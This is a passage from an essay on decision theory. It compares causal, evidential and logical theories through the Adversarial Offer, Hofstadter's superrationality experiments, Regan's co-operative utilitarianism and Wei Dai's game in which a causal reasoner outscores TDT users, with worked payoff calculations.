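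In the Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and a buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and both believe her prediction is 75 percent accurate. Whichever box he buys has a one-in-four chance of containing the $3, so its expected value is 75 cents. An evidential reasoner buys neither box, because buying one loses 25 cents on average.

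A causal reasoner works with the probabilities he has before he takes his own choice into account. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. A box with at least an even chance of holding $3 is worth at least $1.50, so he expects a profit of at least 50 cents and buys. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

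A causal theorist might object that "expected loss" is a disputed notion here. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she proposes to cancel the offer if the buyer pays her 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday, buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. He can't commit himself on Monday to refusing the boxes, so he pays the 20 cents, even though he would have lost nothing by refusing both the cancellation and the boxes.

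Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several ways out for the causal theorist. He might deny that anyone could predict him with 75 percent accuracy, but a seller who predicts even slightly better than a coin toss can adjust the prize and still make a profit. He might toss a coin to choose his box, but CDT doesn't require him to, and a seller who can see that he is randomising can empty both boxes when he does. He might point out that a person's view of a choice often changes with time, and that evidential reasoners also pay to restrict their later choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede this about EDT, but they see a difference. The evidential reasoner changes her mind only when she sees what is in the boxes, in the transparent Newcomb problem, or when she sees the light, in Wells's case. Between Monday and Tuesday the causal buyer learns nothing and loses no influence over the boxes. His evaluation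 changes only because the choice he was predicting on Monday is the one he is making on Tuesday.

They call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It is a stronger objection than the original taunt because the buyer already had the money he loses, so he can't say it was never available to him. But the argument works only if the buyer has a single, definite set of probabilities for the seller's prediction. A buyer who considers several sets, and judges each purchase by the least favourable of them, would buy neither box. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where doing so is better by $1,000 under every set of probabilities.

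## Theories that work best when everyone follows them

In the problems so far, one agent faced a predictor or a seller, and it hardly mattered which decision theory the other party used. When several people choose at once, a theory's results also depend on how many of them follow it. The philosopher Donald Regan saw that we can then test a theory in several ways. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, applied his tests to moral theories, but they make sense for any theory of choice:

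- The individual test: does a person who follows the theory do as well as she could, given what everyone else does?
- The universal test: if everyone follows the theory, do they do as well as they could together?
- The group test: whoever the followers are, and however many, do they do as well as they could together, given how the rest behave?

These tests can disagree. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule "always defect" passes the individual test because defection dominates, but it fails the universal test because two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 5. The rule "always cooperate" passes the universal test because two followers get 5 each, but it fails the individual test because a lone follower who meets a defector gets 0 when she could have had 1. The 1944 complaint about rules that are optimal only if everyone else conforms applies to rules like "always cooperate".

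### Hofstadter's superrational players

In a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Hofstadter argued that rational people would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma even if they played it only once. To see whether people do, he had written to twenty friends. Each had to reply with C for cooperate or D for defect, without consulting anyone, and each reply counted as a move against all nineteen of the others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector matched with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. So each friend would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He asked them to make as much money as they could for themselves, and not to worry about who came out ahead.

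Hofstadter hoped his friends would notice that a valid argument leads everyone who understands it to the same conclusion. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. If reasoning can determine what to do in the game, the answer must be the same for all twenty players, since they are all in the same situation. Rational players will therefore either all cooperate and get $57 each or all defect and get $19 each, and they cooperate because each prefers $57.

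Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated. Each cooperator earned $3 from each of the other five, or $15. Each defector earned $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the other thirteen defectors, or $43. A cooperator who had switched to defecting would have earned $39.

This doesn't tell us much about how well Hofstadter's reasoning pays, because the cooperators whose reasons he reports hadn't used it. One had tossed a coin. Another said he would feel better about $3 gained by cooperating than $10 gained by defecting, and a third didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Scott Buresh, who defected, came closest to the argument. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, guessed almost exactly right that about a third of the others would cooperate, and calculated that he would earn roughly three times as much by defecting.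 He treated his inclinations, but not his final decision, as evidence about the other players.

Causal reasoners can accept most of Hofstadter's argument, including that all rational players will give the same answer, but they think that answer is to defect. Hofstadter's friend Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over it, but he couldn't dismiss the thought that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Hofstadter replied to such reasoning that anyone who finds an argument for defecting compelling must expect the others to find it compelling too. This is true, and a causal reasoner does expect it, but she denies that it gives her a reason to cooperate, just as she denies that an accurate predictor gives her a reason to leave the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem.

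Hofstadter called his ideal players *superrational*, meaning that they are rational and also rely on the others to be rational, to rely on everyone else's rationality, and so on. He agreed that a person whose decision is independent of the others' should defect. A superrational player who knew what Hofstadter's friends were like would therefore have defected, as most of them did.

We can use his payoffs to work out what she should do in a mixed group. Suppose she knows that k of the other nineteen players will reason exactly as she does, and that the rest will defect whatever happens. If she cooperates, she earns 3k dollars. If she defects, everyone defects and she earns $19. So she should cooperate if at least seven others reason as she does. Now suppose the rest will instead cooperate whatever happens. Cooperating then earns her $57, and defecting earns her k + 5(19 − k), or 95 − 4k, dollars,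 so she should cooperate if at least ten others reason as she does. Superrationality never requires her to cooperate when she knows every other player will defect, but it does require her to estimate how many people think as she does.

That may be hard to estimate. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld describes one version of the game in which the organiser tells the players that they are all rational, and another in which he tells them that they all think alike about strange problems. The second gives a player a more direct reason to expect her choice to match the others'. Oesterheld defends superrational cooperation, but he thinks it has few implications for dealings between people on Earth, since we usually have other evidence about what other people will do.

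Small doubts about what others will do can also grow. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a logician, invented a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter would refrain without hesitation, while Wolf said he would push, even if the other players were all logicians. If each of the other nineteen independently has a chance e of pushing, refraining is worth 1,000(1 − e)¹⁹ dollars on average, which is more than $100 only if e is below about 11 percent. Hofstadter feared that a player who wavered slightly would realise that the others were probably wavering too, which would make her waver more, until everyone pushed. He called this *reverberant doubt*, and noted that quick thinkers might give in to it sooner than slow ones.

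He also tried out superrationality on his readers. His magazine offered a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and anyone could enter as many times as they liked by writing a number on a postcard. He estimated that 10,000 people had studied the problem carefully. Ideally, each of them would have rolled an imaginary die with 6,667 faces and sent in a single entry only if one particular face came up, which would have made the expected prize nearly $520,000. A few readers wrote that they had done this, lost the roll, and so not entered. But fourteen others entered a googolplex times, and any one of those postcards was enough to reduce the prize to practically nothing.

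### Parfit on theories that defeat themselves

Hofstadter thought the fourteen defectors were irrational, because they did worse than they would have if everyone had cooperated. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked whether this kind of argument can refute a theory of rationality.

In Parfit's framework, a theory gives each person certain aims. It is *directly individually self-defeating* if someone who successfully follows it is certain to achieve her own aims less well as a result. It is *directly collectively self-defeating* if, when everyone successfully follows it, they are certain to achieve each person's aims less well than if nobody had followed it. The indirect versions concern the effects of trying to achieve the aims or of being disposed to pursue them. They led to a dispute between Parfit and the philosopher David Gauthier.

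Parfit's main target was the self-interest theory, which holds that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for herself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it recommends defecting, the theory is collectively but not individually self-defeating. Parfit denied that the theory therefore fails in its own terms. It is a theory about what is rational for one person to do, not about whether people would benefit if they all followed it, and each defector did what was best for herself given what the other did.

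Parfit thought common-sense morality was more vulnerable. Suppose two parents can each either benefit their own child or give a larger benefit to the other's child. Common-sense morality requires parents to give priority to their own children. If both do so, both children get the smaller benefit, so each parent has done worse by her own child than if both had helped the other's. Since a morality is something we are all supposed to follow, Parfit counted this against it. *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* (Adams 1989) reports that Parfit found the self-interest theory, consequentialism and common-sense morality all self-defeating in at least one way, but held that only common-sense morality fails in its own terms as a result.

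Parfit's reply protects the self-interest theory from this objection. A defector can truthfully tell the other player that her own defection gained her 1 and that his defection hurt her. But if bad results from universal adherence don't count against a theory of individual rationality, good ones don't count in its favour either. A defender of superrationality who accepts the reply can't just point to the $57 that everyone could have had. She has to argue that each player does better for herself by cooperating, which requires saying that the other players' choices depend on that player's choice in some evidential or logical sense.

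The claim that the self-interest theory is collectively self-defeating also relies on an assumption about decision theory. The self-interest theory gives each player an aim, but it doesn't settle how she should evaluate her options when another player is likely to make the same choice. Two selfish evidential reasoners who know that they think alike will both cooperate, each believing that this is best for herself. So when the players think alike, selfishness leads to the bad result only if they are also causal reasoners. All three kinds of theory can lead to it in a dilemma between strangers.

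The reply that a theory concerns individuals only also doesn't help a theory that fails the individual test, where a follower does worse than she could have done, given how the others behaved. And someone choosing a theory to teach to a whole community has good reason to care what happens when everyone follows it, even if a single student asking what to do today does not.

### Two people with two buttons

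It might seem that following a theory together can lead to bad results only if people have different aims. Regan found that this can happen even when they all want the same thing. He imagined two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and must either push it or leave it alone. Neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers give the value of the whole outcome, which is all that either of them is trying to improve:

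| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Act utilitarianism requires each person to do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances, which include what other people do. If both push, both have followed the theory, since either would have reduced the value from 10 to 0 by not pushing. If neither pushes, both have also followed it, since either would have reduced the value from 6 to 0 by pushing alone. Act utilitarianism therefore passes the individual test but fails the universal one. It isn't collectively self-defeating in Parfit's sense, because a bad result isn't certain. Regan proved that people who achieve the best result together must all be following act utilitarianism, since if one of them could have improved matters by acting differently, the result wouldn't have been the best. But Regan wanted a theory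 that guarantees the best result when everyone follows it, and act utilitarianism doesn't.

It seems obvious that both should push, and Regan agreed, but he denied that act utilitarianism makes it obvious. Suppose Whiff treats Poof as equally likely to push or not. Pushing is then worth 5 and not pushing is worth 3, so he pushes, and Poof can reason in the same way. This works only because of the particular numbers. If the outcome in which Whiff pushes alone is worth 5 instead of 0, the same reasoning leads Whiff to push (7.5 against 3) and Poof not to (5 against 5.5). They end up with 5, less than the 6 they would have got if neither had pushed. An agreement to push doesn't solve the problem either, because if both break it, each has still done the best thing given what the other did.

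They also cannot always rely on the thought that people in the same position should do the same thing. In another of Regan's cases, the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best result requires two people in identical positions to act differently. If they reason exactly alike and choose independently, they do best if each pushes with a probability of 0.8, which has an expected value of 3.2. So superrational players can also miss the best result when everyone is superrational.

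### Rules when few people comply

Rule consequentialists judge rules instead of acts. In the version Regan considered, each person should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. In the button case the rule is "push", and two people who follow it are certain to get 10. The usual objection is that following such rules can turn out badly when few others do. If Whiff follows the rule and Poof doesn't push, the outcome is worth 0, but it would be worth 6 if neither pushed.

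The same happens in larger groups. Regan described 100 people who can either produce 1 unit of good each on their own or join a project that produces 110 units if at least 60 people join. If everyone joins, the total is 110, and if nobody joins, it is 100. "Join" is therefore a better rule than "stay out" for everyone to follow. (It would be better still if exactly 60 joined, for a total of 150.) But if only 59 people follow the rule, the project fails, and the total is 41.

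One reply is to build other people's behaviour into the rules. Whiff and Poof might follow the rule "push if the other pushes, and otherwise don't". Regan points out that they would both be following this rule if neither pushed, so it has the same defect as act utilitarianism. Other sets of rules guarantee 10 if both people follow them. One requires both to push whatever happens. Another requires Poof to push whatever happens and Whiff to do whatever Poof does. These sets differ about what Whiff should do if Poof doesn't push, but we can't choose between them by imagining that everyone follows them, because then Poof always pushes. Regan thought the rule consequentialist's basic mistake was to use results in a world where everyone complies to choose rules for dealing with people who don't.

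Gerald Barnes had proposed that a person need only follow *some* set of rules that would be ideal if everyone followed it. But Whiff could then follow the set under which he copies Poof, and Poof could follow the matching set under which he copies Whiff. If neither pushes, each has followed an ideal set of rules, and the outcome is worth 6.

Another reply is to assume less than full compliance from the start. The philosopher Brad Hooker favours the rules that would do the most good if about 90 percent of each new generation accepted them, and he includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, which limits the worst results. However, rules chosen for 90 percent acceptance may still work badly where only 10 percent of people accept them.

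The economist Roy Harrod suggested a test that avoids choosing a fixed percentage. Where a practice isn't general, he asked whether the gain from conscientious people alone adopting it would outweigh the loss. Conscientious people should then join the project if there are sixty of them, but not if there are only fifty-nine. Jonathan Harrison objected that this was either circular or self-contradictory, since each conscientious person must first find out who the others are, and they are trying to find out the same thing about her. Regan thought Harrod was right and set out to show that the idea could work.

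### Requiring a way of deciding

Regan calls the group test *adaptability*. A theory is adaptable if, in any situation, the people who follow it together produce the best results they can, given how everyone else behaves. An adaptable theory also passes the individual and universal tests, but a theory can pass both without being adaptable. Suppose a theory has its followers make a joint plan only when everyone present follows it, and otherwise has each do what is individually best. If we add to the button case a bystander who doesn't follow the theory and whose choices make no difference, Whiff and Poof may both leave their buttons alone and get 6.

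Regan then proved that a theory can't be adaptable if it is purely act-directed, meaning that whether you have followed it depends only on which of the available acts you do. The proof needs only the button case:

1. Suppose that some purely act-directed theory is adaptable, and that Poof doesn't push.
2. The best Whiff can do is not to push either, since 6 is better than 0. An adaptable theory passes the individual test, so Whiff follows it only if he doesn't push.
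3. Because the theory is purely act-directed and can't require the impossible, not pushing is also *enough* for Whiff to have followed it.
4. The same is true of Poof when Whiff doesn't push.
5. So if neither pushes, both have followed the theory. But together they have produced 6 when they could have produced 10, so the theory isn't adaptable after all.

The third step fails if the theory also requires something about how people decide. Regan's own theory, *co-operative utilitarianism*, requires each person to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best results possible, given how the others behave. She has to:

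1. be ready to do her part in a joint plan;
2. work out which other people are also willing, understand the situation and can correctly identify the others who are willing;
3. find out how everyone else is behaving or would respond;
4. identify the best plan for the cooperators, given that behaviour;
5. do her part in it.

If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff treats his behaviour as part of the circumstances and doesn't push either. If both are willing and recognise each other, both push. Whiff in effect treats Poof the way a user of timeless decision theory treats the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

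The second step is the hard one, because Whiff must judge whether Poof has correctly judged Whiff. Regan wrote a longer procedure in which people check one another's conclusions and start again if necessary. He proved that those who complete it successfully take a finite number of steps and together produce the best result. He admitted that his theory alone doesn't fully explain how they all stop checking at the same point.

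The guarantee also applies only to people who *succeed* in following the theory. Suppose Whiff and Poof are both willing to cooperate, but each wrongly believes that the other is not. Neither pushes, and the outcome is worth 6. Regan's theory is still adaptable, because neither of them has followed it, but its adaptability doesn't help two people who tried as hard as they could to follow it. Reverberant doubt could produce this result. Regan recommended a simpler procedure for everyday use, and conceded that people who use it will often fail to satisfy the full theory.

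Adaptability also leaves out the consequences of using the procedure itself. Regan imagined a mad telepath who would bomb a department store if he detected Whiff deciding in the cooperative way. Whiff would do more good by using another procedure, but the definition includes only the results of pushing or not pushing. Defenders of functional decision theory use a similar exclusion when they restrict themselves to fair problems.

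Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, agrees that altruists who each follow their own individual reasons often do worse than altruists who ask what they should do as a team. He concludes that utilitarians should accept both individual and team reasons as fundamental. The two can then conflict, which Regan hoped to prevent with a single theory.

### Shared goals and opposed interests

Regan's test assumes that everyone accepts the same ranking of outcomes. He pointed out that people who all want the best overall consequences can't face a real Prisoner's Dilemma. If each had an act that was best whatever the others did, we could start from any pattern of behaviour and switch people to those acts one at a time. No switch would make the outcome worse, so the final pattern would be at least as good as the original. A real dilemma requires players with different goals, and Regan defined cooperation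 as requiring a shared goal. He admitted that many people would also say two prisoners had cooperated if both resisted the temptation to defect, but he didn't extend his theory to cover such cases.

The extension is difficult because each selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would most like to be the only defector, so the players don't agree on which result is best. We might ask only that followers avoid a result when all of them would prefer the same available alternative. That rules out mutual defection, but it permits a theory under which one follower always exploits the other.

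Oesterheld suggests that superrational agents with different values should maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, which would give them a shared goal. With equal weights, mutual cooperation scores 10, one-sided defection scores 6 and mutual defection scores 2, so both players should cooperate. But if the first player's payoffs counted more than five times as much as the second's, the best plan would be for the first to defect and the second to cooperate. The players therefore need to settle on the weights before they can apply Regan's test, and each would prefer weights that favour her.

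Even with equal weights, the individual test and the group test can now conflict. In the button case, when Whiff and Poof produce 10, neither could do better by switching alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when both players cooperate and get 5, either could get 6 by defecting if the other still cooperated. Regan's proof that an adaptable theory passes the individual test depends on a shared goal, so it doesn't apply here. A causal reasoner will say that each cooperator failed to do the best she could for herself, but an evidential or logical reasoner whose choice is tied to the other player's will say that she never had a real prospect of getting 6.

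Whiff and Poof also share a single score, so if Poof refuses to cooperate, he makes the outcome worse for both and can't end up ahead of Whiff. When each person has a separate payoff, someone who doesn't follow the theory can do better than those who do, at their expense.

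## One causal reasoner among agents who cooperate with their own kind

In August 2009, soon after Yudkowsky had outlined timeless decision theory (TDT), Wei Dai posted a game in which TDT users seemed to lose to a causal reasoner. Dai had proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) himself, so he was not hostile to the approach.

The game has three players, all computer programs. The organiser has already written two of them, which use TDT and cannot alter their own procedures. One tries to maximise the number of paperclips and the other the number of staples, so neither places any value on how the other does. You write the third program knowing how these two work, and they read yours before the game. The organiser then picks two of the three at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above, without telling either which opponent it faces.

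Suppose you submit a program that follows CDT. Each fixed player is equally likely to face the other fixed player or your program. Your program always defects, while the two fixed players run the same procedure and so make the same choice. For a fixed player, cooperating is therefore worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 0, or 2.5, and defecting is worth 1, because then everyone defects. So the fixed players cooperate, and your program gets 6 whenever it plays. If you submit a TDT program instead, all three cooperate and yours gets 5.

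Submitting a causal reasoner instead of a TDT program gets you the extra point but halves a fixed player's average, from 5 per game to 2.5.

### Would a TDT user replace her own procedure?

Dai's case is awkward for TDT because TDT's defenders complain that, by CDT's own standard, its users should sometimes stop using it. Suppose a causal reasoner expects to face Newcomb's predictor next week, and the predictor hasn't examined her yet. She would want to turn herself into a one-boxer now, since that would cause the predictor to fill the closed box. A procedure is *reflectively consistent* if someone who uses it to choose a procedure would keep it. Yudkowsky had claimed that TDT is reflectively consistent in every problem where your payoff depends on the type of decision you make and not otherwise on the algorithm that produced it.

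A TDT user who has to write the third program in Dai's game will submit a causal reasoner, even though the game looks like a problem of that kind. The fixed players cooperate whichever program she submits, so she compares 6 with 5, as a causal reasoner would. Dai then supposed that the TDT user had to play in person and could rewrite herself beforehand. If enough was at stake, she would turn herself into something that defects. The other two players can't rewrite themselves, so her decision to do it wouldn't mean that they had done the same.

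Yudkowsky replied that this should never happen, because anything that gives a TDT user a reason to rewrite herself as a defecting causal reasoner should already give her a reason to defect. Dai answered that the rewriting disguises her as someone who has always been a causal reasoner. The other players read her program, and they might respond differently to such a person than to a TDT user who plans to defect.

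TDT fails to endorse itself in Dai's game because a TDT user can rewrite herself and the other two players can't. If all three could, she would expect the others to reach the same conclusion as she does. She would then compare 5 for all staying as they are with 1 for all becoming defectors, and she would stay as she is.

### Larger populations

The same thing happens in a large population. Suppose a share q of its members use TDT and the rest use CDT. Everyone knows q, but nobody can tell who uses which theory, and people meet in random pairs to play once.

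A TDT user who cooperates gets 5 from another TDT user and nothing from a causal reasoner, for an average of 5q. If TDT users defect, each gets 1 from everybody. So they cooperate when 5q > 1, or q > 0.2. A causal reasoner then gets 6 from each TDT user and 1 from each other causal reasoner, for an average of 6q + (1 − q), or 5q + 1.

| Share using TDT | TDT user's average | Causal reasoner's average |
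|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.75 | 5.75 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Causal reasoners get exactly 1 more than TDT users whenever the TDT users cooperate, because defecting gains 1 against either move. But their payoff also depends on the TDT users. Each member of an all-TDT population gets 5, and a causal reasoner in a mixed population gets more than that only if q is above 0.8.

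The threshold of 0.2 comes from these payoffs. In general it is (P − S)/(R − S), where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. If R were 2, P were 1 and S were 0, the threshold would be one half, and the fixed players in Dai's game would have no reason to prefer cooperating.

In such a population, causal reasoners score higher than TDT users whenever q exceeds 0.2. Over the same range, a TDT user would lose if TDT's output were to defect, because all the TDT users would then defect and her average would fall from 5q to 1. Cooperating is therefore the best output for the procedure they share, even though they score lower than the causal reasoners.

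A TDT user would gain 1 if she alone became a causal reasoner. She can reply that choosing a move doesn't give her that option. But this is close to Rachel's reply in Newcomb's problem, which didn't impress defenders of logical theories. Greene's method of comparing theories also favours CDT here. If one newcomer to a population of TDT users follows TDT and another follows CDT, the one who follows CDT earns more.

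### Two children, and a tournament of a hundred

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, gave a version with no designer. In it, two parallel universes each have a large population of TDT users. Alice is born in one and uses TDT. Bob is born in the other and uses CDT because of a random mutation. Both look like everyone else, and both go on to play many anonymous Prisoner's Dilemmas with their neighbours. With the usual payoffs, Alice gets 5 a game and Bob gets 6.

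This is a cleaner comparison than Dai's, because Alice and Bob have the same neighbours. In the three-player game, the causal reasoner's 6 is 3.5 more than a fixed player's average of 2.5. Only 1 of that comes from defecting, and the other 2.5 arises because the causal reasoner never plays against itself, while each fixed player meets it half the time.

*99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses a tournament between 99 logical reasoners and one causal reasoner. Jaime Sevilla commented there that he couldn't see how the logical reasoners were losing. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, he calculated that a logical reasoner would score 198 (99 × 2) by cooperating throughout and 100 by defecting.

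These totals are slightly wrong. If everyone plays everyone else once, each person has 99 opponents. A logical reasoner gets 2 from each of the 98 other logical reasoners and nothing from the causal reasoner, for a total of 196. The causal reasoner gets 3 from each of his 99 opponents, for a total of 297. If the logical reasoners defected, everyone would get 99. Sevilla was right that a logical reasoner does better by cooperating, since 196 is more than 99, but his comparison left out the causal reasoner's 297.

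### Is the contest fair?

Yudkowsky replied to Dai in 2009 that the game might fall outside the problems his own claim covered. He suggested that the TDT players respond to how your decision depends on theirs, so TDT and CDT face different payoffs for the same move.

Yudkowsky developed this in 2016 with a story about a $20 bill lying in the street. Two days ago, a powerful predictor would have bombed an orphanage if it had predicted that the logical reasoner's algorithm would output picking up the bill. The logical reasoner leaves the bill alone. A causal reasoner says that the predictor is long gone and pockets the money. He considers the situation fair because anyone who picks up the bill now gains $20 and can't affect the orphanage. The logical reasoner considers it unfair because a disaster depended on her algorithm's output and not on his.

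We can apply this to the tournament by having each newcomer face the same 98 logical reasoners, which removes the small difference in opponents. With Sevilla's payoffs, the totals are these:

| Newcomer | Total if the newcomer's procedure returns "cooperate" | Total if it returns "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoner | 196 | 98 |
| Causal reasoner | 196 | 294 |

The logical reasoner can't get 294, because 98 other people will defect if her procedure returns "defect". In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the same choice brings every newcomer the same payoff, whatever theory produced it. So a defender of logical theories can accept Newcomb's problem as a fair test and reject the tournament without changing her standard.

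But that standard excludes any contest in which some of the other players use your theory and this changes what you can expect from your move. Those are the contests in which we wanted to know how the theory performs. The orphanage is also a poor match for the tournament, because the bomber singled out one algorithm for punishment, while the 98 players are using their own theory for their own ends. Yudkowsky conceded that the tournament seems natural or realistic in some sense, and that the orphanage case, taken at face value, is enough to refute the general claim that logical reasoners get rich in every problem that is fair to causal reasoners and in some other problems too.

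The figure of 98 in the table raises a further difficulty, because it depends on what would happen if a deterministic program returned something that it doesn't return. Functional decision theory (FDT) needs many such facts, and nobody has a general way to find them. According to *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026), the facts don't exist, the problem of finding them isn't well posed, and FDT can't be adequately formalised. If that is right, a logical reasoner can't say that she faced a worse set of payoffs, because nothing makes it true that defecting would have got her 98.

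She could instead treat her choice as evidence and ask how many of the others are likely to defect given that she does. This gives the same numbers when the players know that they think alike. But then evidential decision theory has the same problem, because a causal reasoner will outscore a population of like-minded evidential reasoners by the same amount.

### A logical reasoner who isn't linked to the others

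Yudkowsky also argued that nothing special about CDT produces the higher score. His example is a newcomer who uses a slightly different logical theory, LDT-Prime, and so doesn't see her choice as correlated with the others'. She defects and does as well as the causal reasoner, but she also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where the causal reasoner does badly. Judged by results, her theory is better than CDT.

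This does show that causal reasoning isn't needed for the higher score, which comes from being free to defect while the others go on cooperating. But the reply raises a problem about how different LDT-Prime has to be. If a small change in someone's program is enough to break the link, logical reasoners will cooperate only with near-exact copies of themselves, which are rare outside thought experiments. Dai made a similar point in 2023, writing that the general hope was that even large differences between programs wouldn't stop UDT users from cooperating, since otherwise their cooperation would have little practical importance. If the link does survive large differences, it is harder to see why it doesn't hold for the user of LDT-Prime.

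An ordinary logical reasoner also can't make herself an exception by deciding to be one. Yudkowsky had noted in 2009 that people can't all act on unusual reasons and end up doing the same thing. If you add noise to your thinking so that you can defect safely, everyone who thinks as you do has the same reason to add noise, and they will add it too. So a user of LDT-Prime must get her independence from something other than a plan to defect, such as an accident of design. The accident still makes her richer than Alice, so Dai's question about Alice's theory remains unanswered.

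### A card that reads "defect"

In the 2009 exchange, Yudkowsky compared the causal player to a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it. TDT users who have a small chance of meeting the card will keep cooperating, so the card will beat them, but that does not make it smarter or more rational.

Yudkowsky was careful with the comparison because a card that reads "take only the closed box" beats causal reasoners in Newcomb's problem, and he wanted to count that against them. His answer depended on who writes the card. A card without an author can't adapt, so one that wins in one game will lose in another. If someone chooses the card because she expects TDT users to cooperate with it, she supplies the intelligence. She is also reasoning about how their decisions respond to hers, and he thought this was already reasoning like a TDT user.

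The card does show that winning one game is weak evidence of rationality. The same is true of the one-boxer's million, so anyone who uses the card against CDT has to defend logical theories by their results across many problems. A causal reasoner also differs from a card in the way Yudkowsky emphasised. He can adapt to new problems, and he defects here because he has worked out that defecting will get him more. And in Slepnev's version, Bob got his theory from a mutation, so nobody chose it to exploit the neighbours.

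A similar argument uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both do terribly. A rock can't swerve, so any sensible theory will swerve to avoid it. Suppose there were an ideal theory that gave a single answer for every game. Two people who used it would have to fare equally well against each other, for instance by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. The rock would then do better against a user of the theory than another user would. If the rock's advantage doesn't discredit the ideal theory, perhaps Bob's success doesn't discredit TDT.

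Dai replied that a rock isn't a decision theory. He was less concerned about whether something can beat a UDT user than about whether an intelligent agent who doesn't use UDT has a reason to adopt it. Newcomb's problem gives causal reasoners such a reason, at least before the prediction is made, but Bob has a reason to stay as he is. He should even avoid handing his decisions to an adviser who uses TDT, since he would then start cooperating and lose a point per game.

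### Punishing whoever submits a causal reasoner

The fixed players in Dai's game read your program before they play. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they tried to make you submit a TDT user by defecting whenever you submitted a causal reasoner. Your causal reasoner would then get 1 and your TDT user 5, so you would submit the TDT user.

Each fixed player gets 5 if this policy works, but 1 instead of 2.5 if it fails. Suppose you would submit a causal reasoner unless deterred, and the policy has a probability p of deterring you. A fixed player's expected payoff from the policy is then 5p + (1 − p), which is more than 2.5 if p is above 0.375, so the policy can be worthwhile even when it is more likely to fail than to work.

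Dai answered that the game would then have at least two equilibria. In one, the fixed players are ready to punish you for submitting a causal reasoner, so you submit a TDT user. In the other, you submit a causal reasoner regardless, and they cooperate because that is then their best response. A TDT user in your position can try to deter them from punishing by being someone who would submit a causal reasoner anyway, just as they can try to deter her from submitting one. Dai asked how to choose between the two equilibria, and Yudkowsky agreed that who acts first in such a contest was an open problem.

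This question is still open for later theories. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* asks how two UDT users can predict and trust each other, and says that UDT has little ability to tell which equilibrium it is in. The punishers need this ability more than most, because each must also be confident that the other will punish. If only one defects, the causal reasoner still gets 6 from the other.

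Dai tried to remove the punishment by changing the story. In one variant, the organiser creates the fixed players after you have written your program, and they know nothing about you. Yudkowsky replied that they might work out that somebody had designed the third player and why. In another variant, everyone knows that most people who enter the game were causal reasoners from the start. The fixed players can't tell a recent convert from a lifelong causal reasoner, so they would have to punish both, and most of the people they punished could never have been deterred. Dai thought this made the threat less believable, though he said he didn't know how to define believability for TDT users.

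Slepnev made the simplest objection, which is that random mutation and evolution don't respond to incentives as a designer does. If Bob's neighbours resolve to defect whenever there may be a Bob among them, they lose the benefits of cooperating with each other, and Bob is born anyway. Punishment might still affect how many Bobs there are in later generations, depending on how success is passed on.

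### Small groups against large ones

Dai returned to the problem in a 2023 list of unsolved questions about UDT. He described a population of mostly TDT or UDT users with a few unidentified causal reasoners. When people are paired at random for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the causal reasoners do better than the others, and Dai asked what this implied. He had come to think that the updateless approach was less a clear advance than a sign that decision theory was more puzzling than anyone had realised. One of the main arguments for UDT had been that other agents would want to become more like its users, but the causal reasoners in this population would not.

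Several people replied that you always benefit if others think your choices are linked to theirs when you know they aren't, just as you benefit from being the only person who can get away with cheating. Dai denied that anybody was being deceived. Everyone knows how many causal reasoners there are, and each UDT user assigns the right probability to meeting one. She cooperates because it is still her best choice.

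A different reply was that the game favours any small group that can defect on a large one. Yudkowsky had raised this possibility in 2009, and we can work out when it happens. Suppose a population consists of two groups of logical reasoners. People in the same group always choose alike, but the groups choose independently. Take a member of a group that makes up a share s of the population:

- If the other group cooperates, she gets 5 when her group cooperates and 6 − 5s when it defects.
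- If the other group defects, she gets 5s when her group cooperates and 1 when it defects.

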